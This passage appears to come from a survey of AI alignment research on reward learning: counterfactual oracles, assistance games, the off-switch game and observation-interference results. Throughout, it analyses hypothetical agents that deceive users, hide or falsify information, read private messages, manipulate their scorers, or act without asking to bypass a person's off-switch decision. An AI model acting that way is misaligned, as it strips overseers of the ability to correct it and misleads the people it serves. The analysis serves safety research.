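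These experiments show that the construction works as defined, but they leave out its hardest parts. The mother's answer counts as correct because the researchers chose a default that asks her, and they also gave the agent its beliefs about what each parent would say.

### Choosing the default policy

If the default policy walked west, the father's answer would be correct. If it walked north, it would ask nobody, so each reward function would keep probability ½ in every environment, and the agent would take the money every time, whatever its parents thought. Defining the default as never switching the agent on can cause the same problem, since people may have no reason to write instructions for a machine that isn't running.

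A default that seeks feedback avoids this problem but may influence the people who give that feedback. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend a safe policy designed to have as little influence as possible. In their gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds and gains nothing by stepping on the tiles that change its reward parameters.

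The assistant with the uncertain plan shows how much the choice of default matters. Suppose that carrying out the plan is worth +1 if the user would have given a plain description a thumbs-up, and −1 otherwise. An embellished description gives the assistant no information about that rating, so it would carry out the plan for an expected value of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The assistant therefore chooses the plain description, which reveals the rating and lets it drop the plan if the user rejects it, for an expected value of 0.62.

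If embellishing were the default, the target would be the rating of an embellished description. The assistant would then embellish to find out that rating, with an expected value of 0.95 compared with 0.90 for a plain description, even though its learning process would still be uninfluenceable.

The counterfactual agent's target also includes the user's mistakes. If the plan had a 0.95 chance of being useful, the evidence agent would carry it out even after a thumbs-down and get an average intended reward of 0.90. The counterfactual agent would obey the rating and get 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.845. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this agent's designers don't have to supply a human model, because the agent can learn from data how people update its reward.

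In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong suggested that a person's everyday wants would be much the same under many defaults, but that their views on the long-term future depend heavily on the details of the default.

### Estimating what a person would have said

The agent never observes the world in which it followed the default policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can still estimate the feedback it would have received there if the same causal mechanisms produce feedback in both worlds. Data from the real world may not be enough to identify those mechanisms.

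Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, give the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. After losing to someone with a flashy mace, a player overrates maces and pays extra for one. To remove the system's incentive to cause this, the designers tell it to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

But the match also teaches the player to use a mace, so the new skill and opinion always appear together in the data. A model in which the opinion causes the purchase predicts no sale in the hypothetical case, while one in which the skill causes it predicts a sale. Both fit the data equally well, and a system that uses the second keeps matching players against maces.

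Biased feedback adds another ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them in a fixed way. It proves that this user's choices can have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user in a different environment. For example, a tool that works half the time will seem to work 70% of the time to someone who mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. Someone who sees only the user's choices can't tell whether the user has this bias or accurately perceives a tool that works 70% of the time. The two users might answer differently if the default policy showed them the tool's true record.

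Biechy and colleagues prove that an experiment can show whether a user has confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict what one already believes. The observer makes the tool fail repeatedly, and an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one keeps using it. The test does not always work for fixed misperceptions.

Awkwardly, the counterfactual design leaves the agent with a reason to gather information. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions behind their other designs, the agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to learn more about what that function would have been under the default. The agent would usually do this by paying attention to people, but it could also sabotage their tools or, in Everitt and colleagues' example, forcefully interrogate them.

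The people in a hypothetical world may also behave in ways the designers didn't expect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) discusses an agent that plans in a model of the world where the terminal for changing its goal doesn't work. In simulations, the modelled people physically attacked the agent because they had no other way to correct it. These attacks had odd effects on the agent's behaviour in the real environment.

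### Corrections that the default would not have produced

Suppose the default policy for the dirt-dumping vacuum robot is to stay on its charger. The owner sees the robot dumping dirt and tells it that only a clean floor counts. If the robot had stayed on its charger, it would not have dumped dirt, and the owner would have had nothing to correct. A robot that learns from the feedback it would have received under the default policy can therefore ignore the complaint, except as evidence of what the owner would have said if it had stayed on its charger.

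Everitt and colleagues identify this drawback and suggest combining the counterfactual design with one of their others. The agent would ignore future changes to its learning process, as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function, so it would have no reason to stop people from replacing the process. If the counterfactual target caused problems, people could switch to a process that always returns the current reward function, and then correct that function directly.

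### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a simpler design in which the hypothetical case sometimes happens. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. If people read its answers before it gets its reward, it may get more reward by manipulating its readers than by answering correctly.

In their design, a random event called an *erasure* occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Let E be the erasure, I_E a number that is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, F the quantity in question and o the answer. One suitable reward is

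$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The expected squared error after an erasure is the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and the average of F. Since nobody reads the answer, o affects neither the variance nor the average. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody sees the answer. The oracle is still a signal maximizer, but it can earn reward only when nobody has read its answer, so it cannot gain reward by influencing readers.

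Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but not when people did, because profits were then 30% higher than a correct forecast of what they would otherwise have been.

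An oracle scored on its public forecasts would do better to say 10.5, which would come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For some questions, several answers could come true in this way. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that an oracle scored on what actually happens could pick whichever answer it prefers, and proposes that it report a set of values instead.

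The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automated system can score after an erasure. To ask it whether a medical treatment will work, people must be willing to test the treatment without having seen the answer. They also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

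*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The system keeps learning while in use, and random erasures determine which questions become training examples. Because the system can't predict which questions these will be, they do not differ systematically from the others.

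This protection makes learning slow. If 1 answer in 100 is erased, the oracle learns from only 1% of its answers. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* added that giving it a reward of 0 the rest of the time could confuse it, and another suggested skipping those cases in training. The first commenter also worried that an oracle still exploring at random might produce a harmful message by chance, which people would then read.

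The design also depends on an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. Wei Dai initially argued that a simple program comparing two numbers would be secure enough, but changed position after Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system. A capable oracle might minimize its error by changing the result it is supposed to predict. Wei Dai concluded that training would have to produce an oracle that acts as though it had no influence over that result even if it did, which seems an unnatural thing to aim for.

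Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its answers never become a reward signal. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous ones are rare among the possible predictors and training doesn't favour them. The proof covers goals that might arise within the predictor, not how people use it. If somebody asked an honest predictor which reply would get the highest rating and always sent that reply, the combined system would be a signal maximizer again.

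## Agents that treat feedback as evidence

An evidence agent learns from the feedback it actually receives, while the counterfactual designs use what people would have said in a situation that the agent can't affect. The main framework for building evidence agents is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### The assistance game

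An assistance game has two players, a person and an agent. Its parts are:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where a^H is the person's action, a^R is the agent's and θ stands for what the person wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
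- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The person learns θ at the start and the agent does not. The players then act, observe each other's actions and earn the same reward, which the agent can't see. The best pair of policies maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Under this definition, feedback, like anything else the person does, can be evidence about θ. Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to make that evidence clear.

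Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From that choice, the robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

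### Planning with an unknown goal

If the person's policy is fixed, the agent can treat the person as part of its environment. Its task becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the current state, here θ, is hidden. After each of the person's actions, the agent updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule and judges its own options by their average reward under the updated belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything else about how the person behaved.

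A thumbs-up therefore matters to the agent only because of what the agent learns from it and its effects on the world. As in the plan example, the agent can't gain by tricking someone into giving a thumbs-up, because it accounts for the trick when it updates its belief.

This argument covers only deception aimed at the feedback. The person also acts in the world, and those actions affect the shared reward. If an assistant is sure that its user is about to delete a file they need, falsely telling them that the file is locked raises the assistant's expected reward, unless the user's θ puts a high enough value on honesty. The definition of the game doesn't otherwise forbid the lie.

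Planning under uncertainty also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by a factor exponential in the number of possible values of θ, and their method doesn't require the person to be rational.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show limits to such improvements in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They study a repeated game in which the person sees a new preference each round and acts, and the assistant responds. Their algorithms let the two players, who begin with no shared code, approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity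 theory is false, though particular games may be much easier.

### What an evidence agent wants from feedback

Everitt and colleagues call the evidence agent a *direct learning* agent. Their claim about its incentives rests on three assumptions, each of which removes a kind of arrow from the causal diagram:

1. Feedback does not affect later states of the world, except through what the agent does in response.
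2. What the person wants does not itself affect how the world changes.
3. The intended reward does not depend on the feedback.

Under assumptions 1 and 3, every path from feedback to reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, so the rule for such paths applies. Under assumption 2, the feedback can be informative only about the intended reward. So the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about what the person wants.

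Each assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Assumption 1 fails if good ratings bring an assistant more computing power, which helps it do its job and so gives it a reason to seek good ratings. Assumption 2 fails if a user who wants to move abroad will also give up their flat, because the assistant may then draw out the user's wishes to predict what will happen to the flat. Assumption 3 fails if the designers add a bonus for praise to the reward.

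Assumption 1 also fails in most assistance games, because the person's actions both carry information and change the world, as when a push moves the robot's arm. The claim therefore fits ratings and answers to questions better than physical corrections.

In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible to find out which objects to collect. The TI-ignoring agent meets the user only because the user is on its route. If the grid also had an unreliable source of advice, the direct learning agent would not learn from it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent unsure which reward is right may plan for several possibilities, and so take more care to avoid side effects.

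The claim doesn't limit how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences, and for this reason they consider the result weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents. In the example of the assistant with an uncertain plan, describing the plan plainly and asking for a rating was worth 0.46. An assistant that knew for certain whether the plan was useful would carry out only useful plans and get 0.6. If it could find out by reading the user's private messages, doing so would be worth 0.14 more than asking.

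A defender of the design can reply that people dislike being spied on, so θ should already include a penalty for the intrusion. This works if the agent assigns enough probability to values of θ under which people mind. An agent that has not yet learned that people value their privacy may violate it while learning what else they value.

### Letting a person switch the agent off

Somebody pressing an off switch is the clearest case of a correction that is both evidence and an event in the world. A standard agent has a reason to disable the switch, since the agent can't earn reward once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent that treats feedback as evidence would leave the switch alone.

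"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide.

| Robot's choice | If the person would press the switch | If the person would not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

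Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Suppose that U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than the 0 from switching off. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting can end in four ways:

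| | Person allows the action | Person presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Action is good | probability 0.6(1 − e), worth +1 | probability 0.6e, worth 0 |
| Action is bad | probability 0.4e, worth −1 | probability 0.4(1 − e), worth 0 |

If the person errs with probability e, the value of waiting is 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which is more than the 0.2 from acting when e is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the person never errs, 0.5 if they err a tenth of the time, and 0.1 if they decide by tossing a coin. In the last case, the robot would do better to act.

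The threshold is 0.4 because the robot would be wrong that often if it acted on its own judgement. More generally, if U is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the incentive to wait is the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus the person's error rate e. The robot defers when the person errs less often than the robot would by acting on its own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good will defer only to a person who errs less than 5% of the time.

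Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational person, waiting for the person to decide whether to press the off switch is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot needs to treat a press as a choice that depends on the action's value to the person. If it expected the switch to go off at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the expected value of acting, so the better of acting at once and switching itself off would always be at least as good.

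A fixed error rate is a simplification. Their own model of a fallible person makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

A larger β means a less reliable person. In the example, the person errs 27% of the time when β = 1, so the robot waits, and 42% of the time when β = 3, so it acts. If the stakes were +3 and −3, the person with β = 3 would err 27% of the time and the robot would wait.

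The robot shouldn't always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, in which a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait for the person's decision but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

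### Corrections the agent can't recognize

Even an agent willing to be corrected can be impossible to correct if it misreads what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If the person wants shape A, the only useful next step is to add a block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, added in either order.

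The robot assumes that the person builds as though alone. Someone who wants A always puts the next block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time, so a side block is only twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, its new belief after seeing a side block is 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.25, the new belief is 0.4, so the robot still favours B and finishes it by adding the top block. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and again finishes B. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get A.

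The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person anticipates how it will interpret them. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to rule out A, so a side block must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal in a class of games where a single action can settle the goal. Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends too heavily on the person intending to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it still gives people more control over the outcome, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

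### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

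They first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated person. An assistant that is unsure of the plan makes many mistakes, and the shared reward is noisy because it also includes the results of the person's actions. The main pattern PPO could detect early in training was that touching blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

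Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts what the intended house looks like and what the person will do next, so the search can work without access to the goal.

| | Share of house completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
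|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO assistant received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from acting and doing the work itself.

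The assistant needed to train with a simulated person who behaved like a real one. Models of the person that only maximized reward finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real players finished 80% of it. Models that only imitated recorded players finished at most 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75%, and the final assistant trained with it. With this more capable partner, which finished 90% of the house on its own, the assistant cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert assistant cut them only to 241.

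Real players then built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When players broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero treated the correction as evidence and broke the other misplaced ones too, which impressed them.

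The study shows that an evidence agent can be useful in a fairly complex task, but it didn't test whether the assistant would deceive anyone. It also didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF for comparison, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought people couldn't sensibly compare single moves in this game. During training, a program that had access to the plan calculated the reward exactly, which is impossible for most of what people want.

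### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot the same way. The players' actions are messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user. At the end, another model, which can see the description, judges whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge.

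Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) follow much of this recipe in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, though they don't present it as an assistance game. They gave each simulated user an intent taken from a real conversation, hid it from the assistant, and showed it to two judge models that scored the whole simulated conversation. They varied only the simulated user. One version was a language model told to play a user, and another was also trained on real people's messages to chatbots.

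In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons against the original model, so its training produced no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58%. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help, but using a larger model as the realistic user did.

In Minecraft the reward came from the goal itself, but here it comes from a judge model's opinion of whether the assistant met the goal, so the assistant may still gain by getting a high rating without meeting the goal. Suh and colleagues expected some of this problem and used different judges for their automated tests. Their design still differs from *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which trains a signal maximizer, an assistant that learns to maximize the simulated user's average rating.

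Other researchers have treated users' messages as evidence without building a full game. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-ups to its replies. It motivates the method with a highly idealized user whose next message is a noisy choice based on a hidden reward. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model keep a list of the user's possible goals, adding and removing goals as the conversation goes on.

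*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in making a chatbot plan as an evidence agent. Its method, REVOIR, requires no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights and estimates how much better the chatbot's next action would be. The chatbot asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort the user would spend reading and answering it.

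The calculation can also account for corrections. Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing the more likely reading is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong guess, and doing so subtracts 0.2, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the assistant should answer first.

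On a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Longer reasoning alone did not have this effect. In a test on ambiguous questions, models asked for clarification less often when given more reasoning effort.

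These users were simulated too, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It relies on language models to propose the user's possible goals, predict the user's answers and score the results, so it inherits any tendency to please people that those models acquired in earlier training.

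## When evidence agents still shape the feedback

An evidence agent discounts praise it would have received anyway, but only if its model of the human covers the way it obtained the praise. A gap in that model can give the agent the same reason to influence feedback that a signal maximizer has. Even an agent with a correct model may hide things from people or stop consulting them if it expects this to make them better off.

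### A misread thumbs-up

Suppose the designers of the assistant in the plan example had only plain descriptions in mind when they wrote its human model. The assistant has learned from past ratings that embellished descriptions get a thumbs-up 95% of the time, so it predicts ratings correctly. But it interprets every rating as if it followed a plain description. If it embellishes, it expects one of two results:

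- a thumbs-up, with probability 0.95, which raises its belief that the plan is useful to 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.871 and makes carrying out the plan worth 0.742
- a thumbs-down, with probability 0.05, which lowers the belief to 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.158, so that it drops the plan

The agent's average belief after the rating is 0.95 × 0.871 + 0.05 × 0.158, or about 0.84. It should have stayed at 0.6, because an embellished description gives no information about the plan.

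| Description | What the assistant expects | What the user gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Embellished | 0.95 × 0.742 = 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 |

The assistant embellishes, as the signal maximizer did, even though its objective is still the intended reward. Its learning process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the assistant's choice of description changes the reward function it expects to end up with.

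The incentive comes from a mismatch between how the assistant predicts ratings and how it interprets them. If it used the same wrong model for both tasks, it would give each description a 0.62 probability of a thumbs-up and a value of 0.46. The ratings could still mislead it, but it would have no reason to seek misleading ones. The mismatch arises easily because an agent can learn from data how often people approve but not what their approval means.

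The assistant can prefer to embellish even if its model of the human is only partly wrong. A thumbs-up for a plain description is 4.5 times as likely if the plan is useful as if it is not. For an embellished description, the true ratio is 1, but the assistant prefers to embellish once its model puts that ratio above about 1.9. Designers who notice the problem can correct the model for embellishment, but an agent that compares many ways of presenting its work will tend to choose the one whose value its model overestimates most.

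An agent can misread behavior as well as ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent in an assistance game that systematically misinterprets its supervisor's actions in one state as a wish to stay there, and so values the state far too highly. For example, an agent might see someone spend ten minutes at a jammed door and conclude that they like standing there.

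### Hiding information from the person

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an assistant that shares a person's goal would ever keep information from them. In these games, neither player sees everything, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative view.

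The assistant often has good reason to be open. In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas Lang and colleagues showed that RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages.

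The incentive to interfere appears when the assistant knows something it has no other way to tell the person. Suppose someone asks for a list of the CUDA versions they can install, and only one of the four works with their other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove entries from the list. If the person chooses at random from the full list, they pick the compatible version a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, they always pick it.

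Each removal hides a true fact, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes if a policy is judged as a whole in this way. Even individual interfering actions become unnecessary if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty. Real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to matter in practice.

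An assistant may also falsify what a person sees to find out what they want. In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors, one from AMD and one from Intel, and the person has only a slight preference between them. They care much more about whether a computer is built around graphics chips, and the assistant will soon have to make that choice for them. If the assistant makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine, the person's choice reveals this stronger preference.

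Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right kind of machine is worth 10 to the person, the right processor brand is worth 1, and the assistant starts with no idea which kind of machine they prefer. The false display lowers the value of the first job by at most 1 and raises the expected value of the second from 5 to 10. The agent has deliberately shaped the feedback to make it more informative.

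The trick is useful only because the person picks the machine that looks best. They could instead agree on a code with the assistant, such as choosing the first machine whenever they prefer graphics chips, but people are unlikely to do this when the choice has real consequences. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears if the person and the assistant can message each other freely. Messages from the assistant alone are not always enough, because the assistant needs the person's answer. They also point out that asking every time becomes tiresome when an assistant makes many decisions.

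People's mistakes can be another reason to withhold information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so someone who reads it expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. If people make noisy choices under the same model as in the off-switch game, with β = 1, they choose a setting that is better by x with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x).

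- Summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93
- Manual: ½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86

The assistant does slightly better by showing the summary. With the manual, the person becomes careless when the difference is small, and their extra care when the difference is large doesn't make up for it.

This result depends on the numbers. For a person ten times as noisy, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because knowing that the stakes are high now helps more. Someone who never errs gets 4 from either. Emmons and colleagues prove that at every level of noise there is some game in which the assistant should interfere, which is much weaker than showing that it usually should. The calculation does not use the manual's length, although their intuitive explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread.

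They also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw one number for each product. The assistant saw the other number for some of the products and could hide any product from the person. Hiding products only did harm when the assistant saw none of these numbers, and became more beneficial as it saw more of them.

When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for them. If the assistant knows two of the numbers, this policy raises the average value from 1.00 to about 1.21. Someone who reliably picks the best product they can see would get about 1.33 with nothing hidden, so the policy would make them worse off. An assistant that underestimates how well people choose therefore has a reason to take choices away from them, and their remaining choices give it little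 evidence that it was wrong.

### Private information and the off switch

Hiding products limits what the person can choose, but an agent can also act without asking. In the basic off-switch game, a perfectly rational person always makes the right decision, so the robot never does better by going ahead without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person knew everything relevant that the robot knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

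In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete a user's files. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0 of the operating system, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The assistant knows which kind of code it has, and the user knows which version they are running. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

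| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code they are approving. On version 1.0 the average is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so they agree. The pair's expected value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The user still allows modern code only on version 2.0, where it is worth 5. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, and the expected value would be 2.

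Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on all of its information. An assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less.

A variant of the file example shows how a better-informed user can receive less deference. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

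| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. On 1.0 or 1.1, they refuse the code because it is worth −0.75 on average. On 2.0, they allow it. The assistant's best policy is to ask about both types, which gives an expected value of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

If the user can see the full version number but not the type, they should allow code on 1.1, so that type B can run there, and refuse it on 1.0, where type B would be a disaster. The same answers then apply to type A, and both are wrong, because type A is worth +1 on 1.0 and −2 on 1.1. The assistant does better to run type A without asking, for a total of 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 across the three versions instead of −2 + 3 = 1, and to ask only about type B. This raises the expected value from 1 to 8 / 6, or about 1.33, but the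 user now has the final decision in half of the cases instead of all of them.

A less-informed assistant can also defer less. In another example, a programming assistant decides whether to try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
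| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can count the bugs asks before helping when there are few or some, since only a novice should agree, and goes ahead when there are many, since everyone benefits. This policy has an expected value of (2 + 3 + 4 + 2) / 6 = 11/6. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many". If it asked in both cases, experts would either refuse help worth +2 or accept help worth −1, so it goes ahead in both and asks only when there are few bugs. Its expected value falls to 10/6, and it asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

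Part of the explanation is that asking conveys information. In the first file example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. Changing what either player knows can change which signal is most useful. But Garber and colleagues show that the same reversals can occur with a user who ignores what the question implies. They also give a family of games in which the assistant always defers when it can send no information, and almost never defers when it can send one of two messages. With three messages, it can tell the user everything it knows and can again always defer.

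These policies are optimal under the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, perhaps including the ability to stop a machine. The games last one round and assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff and that both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in real life. Their results do rule out the simple safety argument that showing a person more about what an agent is doing will always make the agent more likely to let the person stop it.

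### Deference that fades

An agent that knows less than a person has a reason to let them decide, but it learns from their decisions. In the off-switch game, the robot waits only for a person who errs less often than it would by acting on its own best guess. As the robot learns, its own error rate falls, so it defers to fewer people. If a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and the person errs a tenth of the time, the comparison is:

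| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
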